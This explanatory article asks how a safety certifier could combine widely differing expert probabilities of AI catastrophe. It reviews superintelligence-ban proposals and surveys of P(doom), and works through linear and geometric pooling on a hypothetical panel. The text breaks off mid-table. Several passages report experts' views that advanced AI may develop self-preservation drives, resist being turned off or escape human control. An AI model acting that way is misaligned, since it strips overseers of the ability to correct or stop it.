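# Combining divergent expert probabilities of AI catastrophe when certifying safety

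## What is a safety certification, and why must expert probabilities be combined?

A safety certification is a formal finding that a system is safe enough to build or deploy. It lifts a prohibition or gives the developer permission to proceed. Regulators of aircraft, medicines and nuclear reactors routinely issue such findings. Several proposals would extend the practice to very capable AI systems, where the harm at issue is catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control.

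A certifying body must decide yes or no, but the experts advising it give probabilities. One expert may put the chance of catastrophe at one in a thousand and another at one in two, even if both are competent and have read the same test results. The body can make only one decision about the system, so it needs a method for getting from these differing probabilities to that decision, and the method it picks can determine whether the system is certified.

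### Where such a decision could arise

The clearest case is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, launched in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale technological risks. Its more than 71,000 signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence to stay in place until the public strongly supports going ahead and there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can do so safely and keep the technology under control. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. In the release, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a signatory, describes the proposal as a demand for adequate safety measures and not a ban in the usual sense. On that reading, the consensus condition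 is a certification requirement, because someone would have to establish that scientists agree before the prohibition could end.

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill in the US Congress to prohibit superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their one-page summary of the bill, defines superintelligence more broadly than the institute does. The definition includes systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains, and systems capable of planning and executing the disempowerment of humanity. The prohibition would be permanent, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), so nobody would ever certify a superintelligent system under this bill.

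The bill would require certification for advanced AI systems that fall short of superintelligence. It would first pause work on these systems and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence, with an advisory board of AI experts. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the pause covers systems whose training took 10^25 or more computing operations, and it ends once the department is fully staffed and has set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that they would also have to submit plans before development and obtain final approval, which is a certification in the full sense, before public deployment. The bill has not become law, and Fortune considered it unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

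A third design is international. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, describes what a prohibition like the institute's could look like. The United States and China would lead a coalition that forbids training runs above 10^24 operations and requires approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. An executive council, with those two countries as its first members, would govern the agreement. The halt would last until developers can proceed without catastrophic risk, potentially for decades. Governments would decide when that point has been reached, and their decision would again be a finding of safety.

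Some proposed conditions avoid the difficulty. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate in March, would stop the construction of new data centers until Congress passes legislation that protects the public from the dangers of AI. Anyone can check whether a law has passed, though people may disagree about whether it is good enough. There is no such check for whether a system that does not yet exist will stay under control.

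Neither the institute nor the two lawmakers explain how to resolve disagreement among experts. In its statement, the institute does not define consensus or specify who decides whether it exists. The word "broad" suggests that some dissent is tolerable, but the institute does not indicate how many experts may dissent or how alarmed they may be. In their summary, Sanders and Casar ask the advisory board to provide independent scientific and technical advice, but they include no procedure for when its members disagree.

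The bill's wording on warning signs has a similar gap, because it sets no level of probability. It would outlaw any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which the text quoted in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) defines as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. An expert who puts the chance at one in ten thousand and an expert who puts it at nine in ten can both agree that a trait could lead there. The bill narrows the definition by listing six such traits, but the first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, and Reason points out that people could dispute what counts as "greatly".

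### Degrees of belief, odds and calibration

The size of these disagreements is hard to judge when people express them in ordinary language. Fortune quotes two employees of AI companies who support the Sanders–Casar bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence "could either go extremely right or extremely wrong". Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself, called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path. Scholz's remark implies that he thinks catastrophe is more probable than any alternative he has in mind, while Cerón Uribe's could be consistent with a probability of 2% or 60%. A body that wants to weigh such views against each other therefore has to ask for numerical probabilities.

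Those numbers are degrees of belief. There is no long run of past superintelligences from which anyone could compute a failure rate, so a probability of 5% here records how strongly a person expects the event given what that person knows. One way to fix its meaning is by comparison. An expert who says 5% finds catastrophe exactly as believable as drawing a red ball, blind, from an urn that holds 5 red balls and 95 white ones. (Betting is the more familiar yardstick, but nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will go extinct.)

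A probability can also be expressed as odds or log-odds. If an event has probability p, its odds are p/(1−p), the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. A probability of 50% gives odds of 1 to 1, and 5% gives odds of 1 to 19. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. They are zero at a probability of 50%, negative below it and positive above it, with no upper or lower limit.

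Odds are the natural scale for learning from evidence. Suppose a safety test gives a result that is three times as probable if the system will cause a catastrophe as if it won't. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, everyone who accepts that description of the test should triple their odds of catastrophe. An expert at 1% moves from 1:99 to 3:99, or about 2.9%. An expert at 50% moves from 1:1 to 3:1, or 75%. The first expert's probability rises by about 2 percentage points and the second's by 25, but both respond equally strongly to the evidence, since their log-odds rise by the same amount, about 1.1.

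The usual test of whether to believe an expert's probabilities is calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events they give a certain probability happen about that often. For example, if a forecaster gave a probability of 10% to each of two hundred events, about twenty of them should have happened.

This test has two limits that matter for certification. The first is that calibrated experts can still disagree. A forecaster who knows only the season and another who can see the rain radar may both be perfectly calibrated over a year, yet give very different chances of rain this afternoon. Widely different probabilities from a panel therefore do not prove that any of its experts is incompetent, and the one who disagrees with the rest may know more.

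The second limit is that the test needs many events with known outcomes, and the event in question can happen at most once. Even a long record of related successes would do little to distinguish between the lower estimates. If the true chance of catastrophe were 0.1% per deployment, the probability that a hundred comparable deployments would all be safe is about 90%; if the true chance were 1%, it is about 37%. A clean record would therefore favour the lower figure by a factor of only about 2.5. An expert's good record on other questions is useful but indirect evidence about this one.

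### The example panel

In a hypothetical example, a certifying body asks five experts for the probability that deploying a particular AI system will lead to catastrophe, and they answer as follows.

| Expert | Probability | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1% | 1 to 999 | −6.91 |
| B | 0.5% | 1 to 199 | −5.29 |
| C | 1% | 1 to 99 | −4.60 |
| D | 5% | 1 to 19 | −2.94 |
| E | 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |

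On the probability scale, E is the outlier, 45 percentage points above the nearest colleague, while the other four are within 5 points of one another. E stands out less on the log-odds scale, where the gap between D and E is 2.94 and the gap between A and C, whose estimates both sound reassuring, is 2.31. Methods of combining estimates differ partly in which scale they treat as the better measure of disagreement. Scher and colleagues note that real experts also differ, though many put the chance of extinction at around 10%.

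The body now has two tasks. It must form a group probability, a single number that represents what the five experts together give it reason to believe. It must also choose an act, which requires knowing what is at stake as well. Confusing these tasks can lead the body to count the consequences twice. This happens if a member raises the group's 2% to 10% "because the consequences would be so terrible" and the body then weighs that 10% against the size of the loss. Under some rules, the body chooses an act without forming a group probability. For example, it may act on the highest estimate it finds credible as a precaution, and it need not believe that estimate to do so.

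### The break-even probability

The simplest bridge from a probability to an act is expected value: multiply the worth of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. Let B be the benefit if the body certifies the system and all goes well, and let L be the loss if it certifies and catastrophe follows. Count refusing as zero, so that B and L both measure the difference from leaving things as they are. If p is the probability of catastrophe, the expected value of certifying is

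(1 − p)B − pL.

Certifying and refusing are equally good when this equals zero. Multiplying out gives B − pB − pL = 0, so B = p(B + L), and therefore

p = B/(B + L).

This is the break-even probability. The body does better in expectation to certify if the probability of catastrophe is below this value, and to refuse if it is above. Expressed as odds, the break-even point is B to L, so the body only needs to estimate the ratio of the two stakes, not each one separately.

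If the loss is twenty times the benefit (L = 20B), the break-even probability is 1/21, or about 4.8%. If each expert decided using only their own probability, A, B and C would certify, and D and E would refuse. D would refuse only narrowly, since at 5% the expected value of certifying is −0.05B.

A vote also combines the experts' estimates, though a body that distrusts numerical probabilities might prefer it. Suppose each expert votes for certification if their own estimate is below the break-even probability of 4.8%. The panel then favours certification by three to two. With an odd number of experts, a simple majority always gives the same result as comparing the median estimate, here 1%, with the break-even probability. Requiring unanimity amounts to using the highest estimate, so E alone can block certification. If "broad scientific consensus" means four experts out of five, the result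 depends on the second-highest estimate, and D's 5% blocks certification because it is 0.2 percentage points above the break-even probability. All three votes would have the same result if E's estimate were 6% instead of 50%.

The main ways of combining the panel's numbers give these results with L = 20B. The last column shows the expected value of certifying if the body uses the combined figure as p.

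| Rule | Figure used | Decision at a 4.8% break-even | Expected value of certifying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool (mean of the probabilities) | 11.3% | Refuse | −1.4B |
| Trimmed mean (highest and lowest dropped) | 2.2% | Certify | +0.5B |
| Geometric pool (mean of the log-odds) | 1.9% | Certify | +0.6B |
| Median | 1% | Certify | +0.8B |
| Highest estimate | 50% | Refuse | −9.5B |

The five experts' estimates are the same in every row. Anyone who could choose the rule after seeing the estimates could therefore choose the decision, which is a strong reason for a certifying body to fix its rule beforehand.

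This example uses stakes that make the rules disagree. They are not estimates of what advanced AI is worth or how bad extinction would be. When L is below about 8B, even the linear pool favours certifying, and only the highest estimate leads to refusal. Between roughly 8B and 45B, the linear pool favours refusal, while the trimmed mean, the geometric pool and the median favour certifying. Above 99B every rule in the table leads to refusal, and above 999B even expert A, the most confident on the panel, would have to refuse. Many people would put the loss from human extinction far beyond a thousand times the benefit of any one system. For them, the choice of pooling rule would matter only if the estimates dropped so far that the pooled probabilities again fell on both sides of a much lower threshold.

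## How far apart are expert estimates of AI catastrophe?

Published estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe range from effectively zero to more than 99%, wider than the example panel's range of 0.1% to 50%. Group medians vary less, from under 0.4% to 25%, depending on who answered and what event the question described.

### The newest estimates

The Summit on Existential Security is an invitation-only meeting for people who lead work on threats to humanity's survival. In February 2026 its organisers asked attendees, "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" Fifty-nine of them agreed to share their answers publicly. The median was 25% and the mean 34%. The answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%.

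These figures are high partly because people who think the danger is remote are unlikely to build a career on it, and so are unlikely to attend such a meeting. The question also doesn't specify a cause, so it covers more than AI, and one respondent wrote that most of their probability came from indirect effects such as nuclear war. Respondents also interpreted "disempowerment" differently. One put the probability of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. A certifying body would have to ask such a respondent how much of their total probability fits its own definition of catastrophe.

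In the autumn of 2026, several researchers who have worked at leading AI companies publicly estimated the risk of catastrophe. Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, said there was at least a 10% chance that AI could lead to extinction and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Geoffrey Irving, former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave about a 50% chance that the development of smarter-than-human AI kills everyone in a TIME essay, *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026).

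A panel could not simply average these three statements. Hubinger's covers only ten years, so his figure for the whole century could be much higher. He and Nanda also gave only lower bounds. Someone who says "at least 10%" might believe the probability is 12%, or might believe it is 40% but choose a lower figure for a sceptical audience.

Another difficulty is that an expert's estimate may already allow for other experts' opinions. People usually quote Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, at 10–20%. *Does AI pose an existential risk?* (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2025) gives that range for extinction within three decades. But *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page of quotations on an advocacy site, quotes him saying in 2024 that he actually thinks the risk is above 50%. Hinton has explained that the higher figure is his own view, while the lower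 range allows for the opinions of other researchers. Both are reasonable to report, but a certifying body needs to know which one it has received, because averaging his 10–20% with his colleagues' estimates would count the colleagues twice.

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award (computing's highest honour) with Hinton, is at the low end. Field (2025) describes LeCun's probability of AI catastrophe, or "P(doom)" in the field's slang, as effectively zero in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. In October 2025, Snoswell and four colleagues, all academics or researchers in AI and related fields, each answered whether AI poses an existential risk, and three of the five said no.

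Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who has long argued that nobody can control superintelligence, is at the other extreme. Field gives his estimate as 99%, and *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) gives it as 99.99%. The two figures differ by less than one percentage point, but their log-odds are 4.6 and 9.2. That gap of 4.6 is only a little smaller than the gap of 5.3 between experts B (0.5%) and E (50%) on the example panel. If the body works in log-odds, carelessness about decimal places in an extreme estimate can therefore matter almost as much as a major disagreement between two experts.

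Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. Someone could favour this because of concerns about jobs, so the result cannot be used as an estimate of the probability of catastrophe.

### Surveys of larger groups

The largest body of numerical estimates is now three years old. In October 2023, the research group AI Impacts wrote to everyone it could reach who had published at six leading AI venues the year before, and 2,778 people responded (AI Impacts, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023). The survey's most quoted figures, a mean of 14.4% and a median of 5%, come from only 655 of them. AI Impacts gave each respondent one of three versions of the extinction question at random, and these 655 answered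 the version with a time limit of 100 years (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the journal article on the survey).

A year earlier, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had asked similar questions of specialists and of superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting events months or a few years ahead. Grace and colleagues report the tournament's median estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100.

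| Who answered | When | Answers | Event | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summit attendees | February 2026 | 59 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, any cause | 25% | 34% |
| AI researchers | October 2023 | 655 | AI causes extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| AI researchers | October 2023 | 1,321 | The same, with no time limit | 5% | 16.2% |
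| AI researchers | October 2023 | 661 | The same, through human inability to control AI, with no time limit | 10% | 19.4% |
| General existential-risk experts | 2022 | 15 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 4.75% | – |
| AI experts | 2022 | Part of a group of 59 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% | – |
| Superforecasters | 2022 | 88 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | – |

The AI experts' median estimate in the tournament was about eight times the superforecasters'. The size of that gap is uncertain because there were so few experts. The 95% confidence interval for the experts' median runs from about 0.5% to 10%, compared with 0.1% to 0.75% for the superforecasters. Individual estimates differed far more than the group medians did. The middle 90% of estimates from the tournament's experts and superforecasters combined ran from about one in a million to 37%, excluding seven people who answered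 exactly zero.

The tournament question covered only extinction, while the other surveys included permanent disempowerment, which explains part of the gap between the highest and lowest estimates in the table. A certifying body needs the probability of catastrophe if it approves a particular system, and no row gives that. This probability can be lower or higher than an expert's estimate for the century. An expert who gives 5% for the century and expects the danger to come from fifty equally risky deployments would put the risk from a single deployment at only about 0.1%. Another expert might also say 5%, but think that all the danger comes from superintelligence and that there is an even chance anyone builds it. For that expert, the risk once someone does build it is 10%.

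A survey average mixes both kinds of reasoning. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment research at OpenAI who joined its board in September 2026, made a conditional forecast, which is the form a certifier needs. As quoted by Axios, he expects humanity to permanently lose control of superintelligence if anyone builds it without more robust alignment, and thinks most people could die if that happens. He gave no probability for either outcome.

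AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024, but Katja Grace, who leads it, wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025 that the results were still coming soon. The 2023 figures therefore remain the usual reference for AI researchers at large, though they predate most of the progress that alarmed Hubinger and Nanda.

### Why the mean is so much higher than the median

The mean exceeds the median in every row of the table that has both figures. Most answers are close to zero, the lowest possible probability, so a few large answers can raise the mean much more than small answers can lower it.

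Half of the 655 researchers gave 5% or less, so they contribute at most 2.5 percentage points to the mean of 14.4%. The other half must contribute at least 11.9 points, so their answers average at least 23.8%. The median of 5% therefore doesn't reflect the large group of researchers who think catastrophe quite likely, and it would be the same if they had all said 6%. The typical attendee at the summit was already worried, but some there also gave much higher estimates than the rest, with nine of the 59 at 70% or more.

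Whoever chooses between the median and the mean therefore favors one decision, perhaps without noticing. A body that puts the loss at nine times the benefit has a break-even probability of 10%, so it would certify if it used the researchers' median but refuse if it used their mean. The choice of respondents matters even more. The mean for the 655 researchers is about three times their median, while the summit attendees' median is more than sixty times the superforecasters' median.

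### Why experts disagree

Field looked for the beliefs behind the estimates. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine-learning conference, and got 111 responses. Participants rated their agreement with nine statements about AI and their familiarity with eight technical concepts, four from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning.

The answers fell into two clusters. People in one cluster see AI as a controllable tool, and they tended to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn off a system that misbehaves, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. Those in the other cluster see advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent and expect drives for self-preservation to emerge on their own. Safety researchers averaged 1.3 on the statement about turning AIs off and academics averaged 2.9, on a scale from 1 (strongly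 disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

The two camps thus disagree about what an AI system is. If it is a tool, catastrophe requires a long chain of human mistakes, so a very low probability is natural. If it is an agent that will resist correction, a single failure to give it the right goals may be enough. People who disagree in this way can easily read the same test results and give estimates that differ by a factor of a hundred.

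Field also found that the least concerned participants were the least familiar with safety concepts, though the most concerned knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning. Among all respondents, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the term. It is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all have reason to seek things like resources and their own survival. Field infers that explaining such concepts better would help. Concern could also lead to familiarity, since people read about dangers that worry them and not about ones they have dismissed. Field's sample included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from one fellowship programme in Cambridge.

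The AI Impacts survey gives some reason to doubt that familiarity with the topic explains much of the disagreement. Respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median chance of catastrophe of 5%, the same as the whole group. Those who had thought about them a lot gave similar or somewhat higher figures.

If experts disagreed mainly because they had missed each other's arguments, long discussion should bring their estimates closer. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, tested this in a study published in 2024, with 22 people it chose because they disagreed. The concerned participants, all specialists, gave a 20% chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. After weeks of structured argument, neither group had moved substantially towards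 the other. They also searched for events before 2030 that would change their minds, but one of the best they found would be expected to narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by only about one point.

The sceptics and the concerned group were closer in their estimates for the next thousand years, giving median probabilities of 30% and 40% respectively that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon and how suddenly things could go wrong. A certifying body might find this useful, because two experts who disagree about timing could still agree that a safeguard is inadequate.

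Accuracy on near-term questions has not settled who is right. In 2025 the institute scored the tournament forecasts that had come due and found that both groups had underestimated progress in AI. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and domain experts 8.6%, that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which happened that July. Overall the two groups were about equally accurate, and the institute found no clear relation between a person's accuracy on near-term questions and their estimate of long-run risk. A certifying body would have learned little from this test about which expert to trust on catastrophe.

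### Do the numbers mean anything?

Some critics doubt that these figures should count as probabilities, first because of who responds. Only 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts could reach took part in 2023, and people who fear AI may be more likely to respond. Grace has a fairly good answer to this for her own survey. The invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk, 95% of those who began the survey finished it, and only about 10% reported a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Stronger evidence is that the median was unchanged among people who had hardly considered the subject. None of this evidence applies to the summit figures, which come from people who already worked on existential risk.

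Answers also shift with the wording, which is a more damaging problem. In the 2023 survey, researchers gave a median probability of 10% to catastrophe through human inability to control AI, but only 5% to catastrophe from AI advances of any kind. The first event is a special case of the second, so it cannot be more probable. Different people were randomly assigned the two versions, so every individual may have been consistent, but the groups were large and similar, and a firmly held belief should not double when the event is described more narrowly. The same researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but did not give the same chance to the automation of every occupation becoming feasible until 2116, though the two milestones are nearly the same.

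The format of the answer may matter more than the wording. During the research for the 2022 tournament, one group of respondents first saw examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then gave their answers in the form "1 in X". Their extinction probabilities were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than answers to the ordinary prompt. AI Impacts argues that a surprising result seen only once should not undermine the other surveys, because a researcher who believed the chance was one in a million would type 0% or 1%, not 5%. That is a fair defence of the median, but it doesn't show which format better captures what people believe, so a certifying body would do well to ask its experts in both.

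O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London (2026) object to asking for probabilities at all. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, they argue that such surveys mask the uncertainty and diversity normal in science. They asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, sorted 3,718 of the replies by hand. Malicious use was the most common worry, at 10.6%, while existential risk accounted for 3.4% and alignment and control for another 4.0%.

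The London survey's open question does not prompt respondents to think about extinction. The answers are good evidence that most AI researchers are not preoccupied with it, but weak evidence about how likely they think it is. A person can think extinction 5% likely and still name misinformation as the biggest worry, because misinformation is already here. The AI Impacts respondents seem to have held similar views. 86% thought false information such as deepfakes deserved substantial or extreme concern, more than for any other scenario on their list, yet their median estimate for catastrophe was 5%. The London survey also had a response rate of 4%, by AI Impacts' account, so it is at least as vulnerable to response bias as the AI Impacts survey.

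It is harder to answer the objection that the experts have no track record, so their calibration cannot be tested directly. Hinton himself calls such numbers "a wild guess" in Scribner's article. Axios observes that inside an AI laboratory, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, whereas outsiders hear it as they would a one-in-ten chance that an aircraft will crash. An expert who means the former would probably accept 3% or 25% just as readily, and that expert's figure is too imprecise for a calculation that depends on the difference between 4% and 5%.

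Those who use the numbers reply that decisions about AI rest on guesses anyway. Grace grants that the forecasts are unreliable, but argues that choosing between rushing a technology and regulating it already involves guessing about benefits and harms, and that the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever happens to decide. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a news summary of Irving's essay, he similarly claims no precision for his 50%, expects the basic disputes to stay open until it is too late to change course, and concludes that people must act while they still disagree.

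In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) says he doesn't know how worried he ought to be, yet he agreed to advise a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety. Part of the case he presents is that lowering the chance of extinction by 0.1% would save more than eight million lives in expectation. This argument doesn't require a settled estimate of the risk, because the expected number of lives saved depends on how much the work would change the probability, not on whether it starts at 2% or 50%.

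The reply shows that a certifying body cannot avoid judging the risk. If the body certifies when the possible loss is 99 times the benefit, it is acting as though catastrophe were less than 1% likely, even if it never states a probability. The reply does not show that the mean or median of a survey is the right judgement, although its supporters sometimes want it to. Grace herself suggests that rough forecasts are often more useful as a reason to do more careful analysis urgently than as exact figures to act on.

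A certifying body can also ask experts whether the probability of catastrophe reaches a threshold, rather than asking for an exact figure. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, began a survey of people with US national security experience on 30 April 2026. IST's *AI and the Future of National Security* reports that nearly half had worked in the Department of Defense. IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports that 61% judged an AI-caused catastrophe to be at least as likely as the threshold they would use to decide whether the United States should keep pursuing AI leadership. An expert who cannot choose between 10% and 30% can still say with confidence that the probability is above 1%, if that is the threshold. But when experts apply their own thresholds, their answers depend on how much risk they would accept as well as how likely they think a catastrophe is. A certifying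 body may want experts to judge only the likelihood, and decide for itself how much risk is acceptable.

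## How do linear and geometric pooling work?

The linear pool averages the experts' probabilities, and the geometric pool averages their log-odds. On the example panel, their results fall on opposite sides of the 4.8% break-even probability. To choose between the rules, a certifying body needs to know how far a single expert can move each result and how each rule behaves when new evidence arrives or someone divides catastrophe into several kinds.

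### The two calculations

For a linear pool, the body first gives each expert a weight. No weight may be negative, and the weights must add up to 1. The pooled probability is then

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ,

where p₁ is the first expert's probability, w₁ is that expert's weight and n is the number of experts. With equal weights on the example panel, each w is 0.2. The five probabilities add up to 0.001 + 0.005 + 0.01 + 0.05 + 0.5 = 0.566, and a fifth of that is 0.1132, or 11.3%.

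The body would calculate the same figure for the overall risk if it were about to pick one of the five experts at random and adopt that expert's probability. E's 50% estimate would have a one-in-five chance of being picked, so it contributes 10 percentage points. The other four estimates together contribute 1.3 percentage points.

For a geometric pool, the body takes the weighted average of the log-odds instead:

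pooled log-odds = w₁ℓ₁ + w₂ℓ₂ + … + wₙℓₙ,

where ℓ₁ is the first expert's log-odds. The panel's log-odds add up to −6.91 − 5.29 − 4.60 − 2.94 + 0 = −19.74, and a fifth of that is −3.95. Raising e to the power −3.95 gives odds of 0.0193, or about 1 to 52, which is a probability of 1.9%.

Geometric pooling gets its name from a second way to calculate the same answer, using geometric means. The geometric mean of five numbers is the fifth root of their product. It is 1.66% for the panel's probabilities of catastrophe and 85.9% for their probabilities of no catastrophe. These add up to 87.5%, so the body divides each by that total to make them add up to 100%, which again gives a 1.9% probability of catastrophe.

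E's 50% has log-odds of zero, so E adds nothing to the sum and affects the geometric pool only because the body divides by five instead of four. Leaving E out would lower the geometric pool from 1.9% to 0.7% and the linear pool from 11.3% to 1.65%.

The two pools differ more when only A and E are combined. Neyman and Roughgarden use the same two figures, 0.1% and 50%, in *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses*, and get about 25% from the linear pool and 3% from the geometric pool. They consider the lower answer sensible if both experts are calibrated, because a forecaster needs very strong evidence to go as low as 0.1%, whereas 50% reflects no evidence either way. This reasoning assumes that forecasters start at 50%. An expert who started near zero would need a lot of evidence to reach 50%.

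Unequal weights change the arithmetic very little. If the body halves E's weight to 0.1 and gives the other four 0.225 each, the linear pool falls to 6.5% and the geometric pool to 1.2%. The body would still refuse certification based on the linear figure.

### Moving one expert at a time

The two rules differ most when an expert gives an extreme estimate. Each row below changes one expert's estimate and leaves the other four unchanged.

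| Change to the panel | Linear pool | Geometric pool |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.3% | 1.9% |
| E goes from 50% to 99% | 21.1% | 4.6% |
| E goes from 50% to 99.99% | 21.3% | 10.9% |
| A goes from 0.1% to one in a million | 11.3% | 0.5% |
| A goes from 0.1% to one in a billion | 11.3% | 0.1% |
| A goes from 0.1% to zero | 11.3% | 0% |

The linear pool can never fall below the highest estimate multiplied by that expert's weight. For E this floor is 0.2 × 50% = 10%, which the pool would reach only if the other four experts all answered zero. To get below 4.8% with E's estimate unchanged, the body would need a panel of at least eleven equally weighted experts, with the other ten at zero. When most estimates are near zero, the highest one therefore almost determines the linear pool, and disagreements among the optimists barely affect it.

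The geometric pool has no such floor. Near zero, a probability and its odds are almost equal, so if an expert with a fifth of the weight lowers an estimate by a factor of 1,000, the pool falls by a factor of about 4, the fifth root of 1,000. The pool falls by roughly that factor when A moves to one in a million, and again when A moves to one in a billion.

High estimates can move the geometric pool just as far, but only when they are close to 100%. E can block certification under the linear pool with any estimate above 17.2%, but needs one above 99.15% under the geometric pool. If Yampolskiy took E's place, a body using the geometric pool would certify with the 99% that Field gives for him and refuse with Scribner's 99.99%.

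This sensitivity also makes the geometric pool easier for a dishonest expert to manipulate. Suppose A wants the group's figure to match A's own 0.1%. A could achieve this with a geometric pool by reporting about one in 2.7 billion, but even a report of zero would only lower a linear pool to 11.3%. Similarly, E could raise the geometric pool to 50% by reporting near-certain catastrophe, but could not raise the linear pool above 21.3%.

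The linear pool limits such manipulation, but E still has an incentive to exaggerate because doing so raises the figure. *Fairness and Strategy-Proofness in Automated Market Makers* (2026) includes a theorem on manipulating geometric pools and cites an impossibility result by Franz Dietrich and Christian List on an approach that leads to the linear pool. A body that suspects strategic answers would have to address them by some means other than choosing between these two rules.

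### A single zero

If any expert with a positive weight answers exactly zero, the geometric pool is zero, however small that weight is and whatever the others answer short of 100%. This is because the log-odds of zero are minus infinity, and adding finite numbers to minus infinity leaves it unchanged. Genest and Zidek (1986), in *Combining Probability Distributions*, the classic survey of the subject, wrote that zeros "constitute vetos". In the same way, an expert who answers 100% forces the pool to 100%. If one expert answers zero and another 100%, the geometric pool is undefined.

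The problem arises in practice, since seven participants in the 2022 forecasting tournament gave extinction from AI a probability of exactly zero. Dietrich and List (2014) avoid it in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* by defining the geometric pool only for experts who give every possible outcome a probability above zero. The statistician Dennis Lindley called a similar requirement Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's advice to the Church of Scotland to consider that it might be wrong.

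A certifying body could enforce the rule by setting a lowest permitted answer, but its choice of that number could determine whether it certifies. Suppose A believes the chance is zero. The geometric pool is 0.5% if the lowest permitted answer is one in a million, and 0.1% if it is one in a billion. With a break-even probability of 0.2%, the body would certify only in the second case.

Baccelli and Stewart (2023), in *Support for Geometric Pooling*, defend the veto when an expert assigns zero because of something they have observed. Suppose two people start with the same probabilities for two tosses of a coin. One sees the first toss land heads, and the other sees the second land tails. Each gives zero to the sequences they have ruled out, and the geometric pool gives 100% to heads followed by tails, which is what both would believe if they shared their evidence. Pettigrew and Weisberg, in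 *Geometric Pooling*, describe a similar case in which the linear pool gives only a third to the true sequence and spreads the rest over sequences that one of the two has already ruled out.

Pettigrew and Weisberg are not persuaded that this favours geometric pooling, since other rules also give the right answer in the example. They add that people who can report their probabilities for every sequence could more easily say what they saw. Neither objection changes the fact that the veto is harmless when a zero rests on an observation. Nobody has observed that a new AI system cannot cause a catastrophe, so a zero on this question reflects only the expert's confidence.

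The veto looks attractive in some other settings. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) lists the lack of a veto as a disadvantage of the linear pool, because no member of a group can then rule out an outcome they find intolerable. That makes sense if the pool determines what the group will do. But in a certification the pool describes what might happen, so an expert who gives catastrophe a probability of zero removes it from the calculation without making it less likely.

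### When new evidence arrives

Suppose that after the panel has answered, a safety test gives a reassuring result that is three times as probable if the system is safe as if it would cause a catastrophe. All five experts accept this ratio, so each should divide their odds of catastrophe by three. The body can either ask them to do this and pool the new estimates, or divide the odds from its existing pooled estimate by three.

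| Order of steps | Linear pool | Geometric pool |
|---|---|---|
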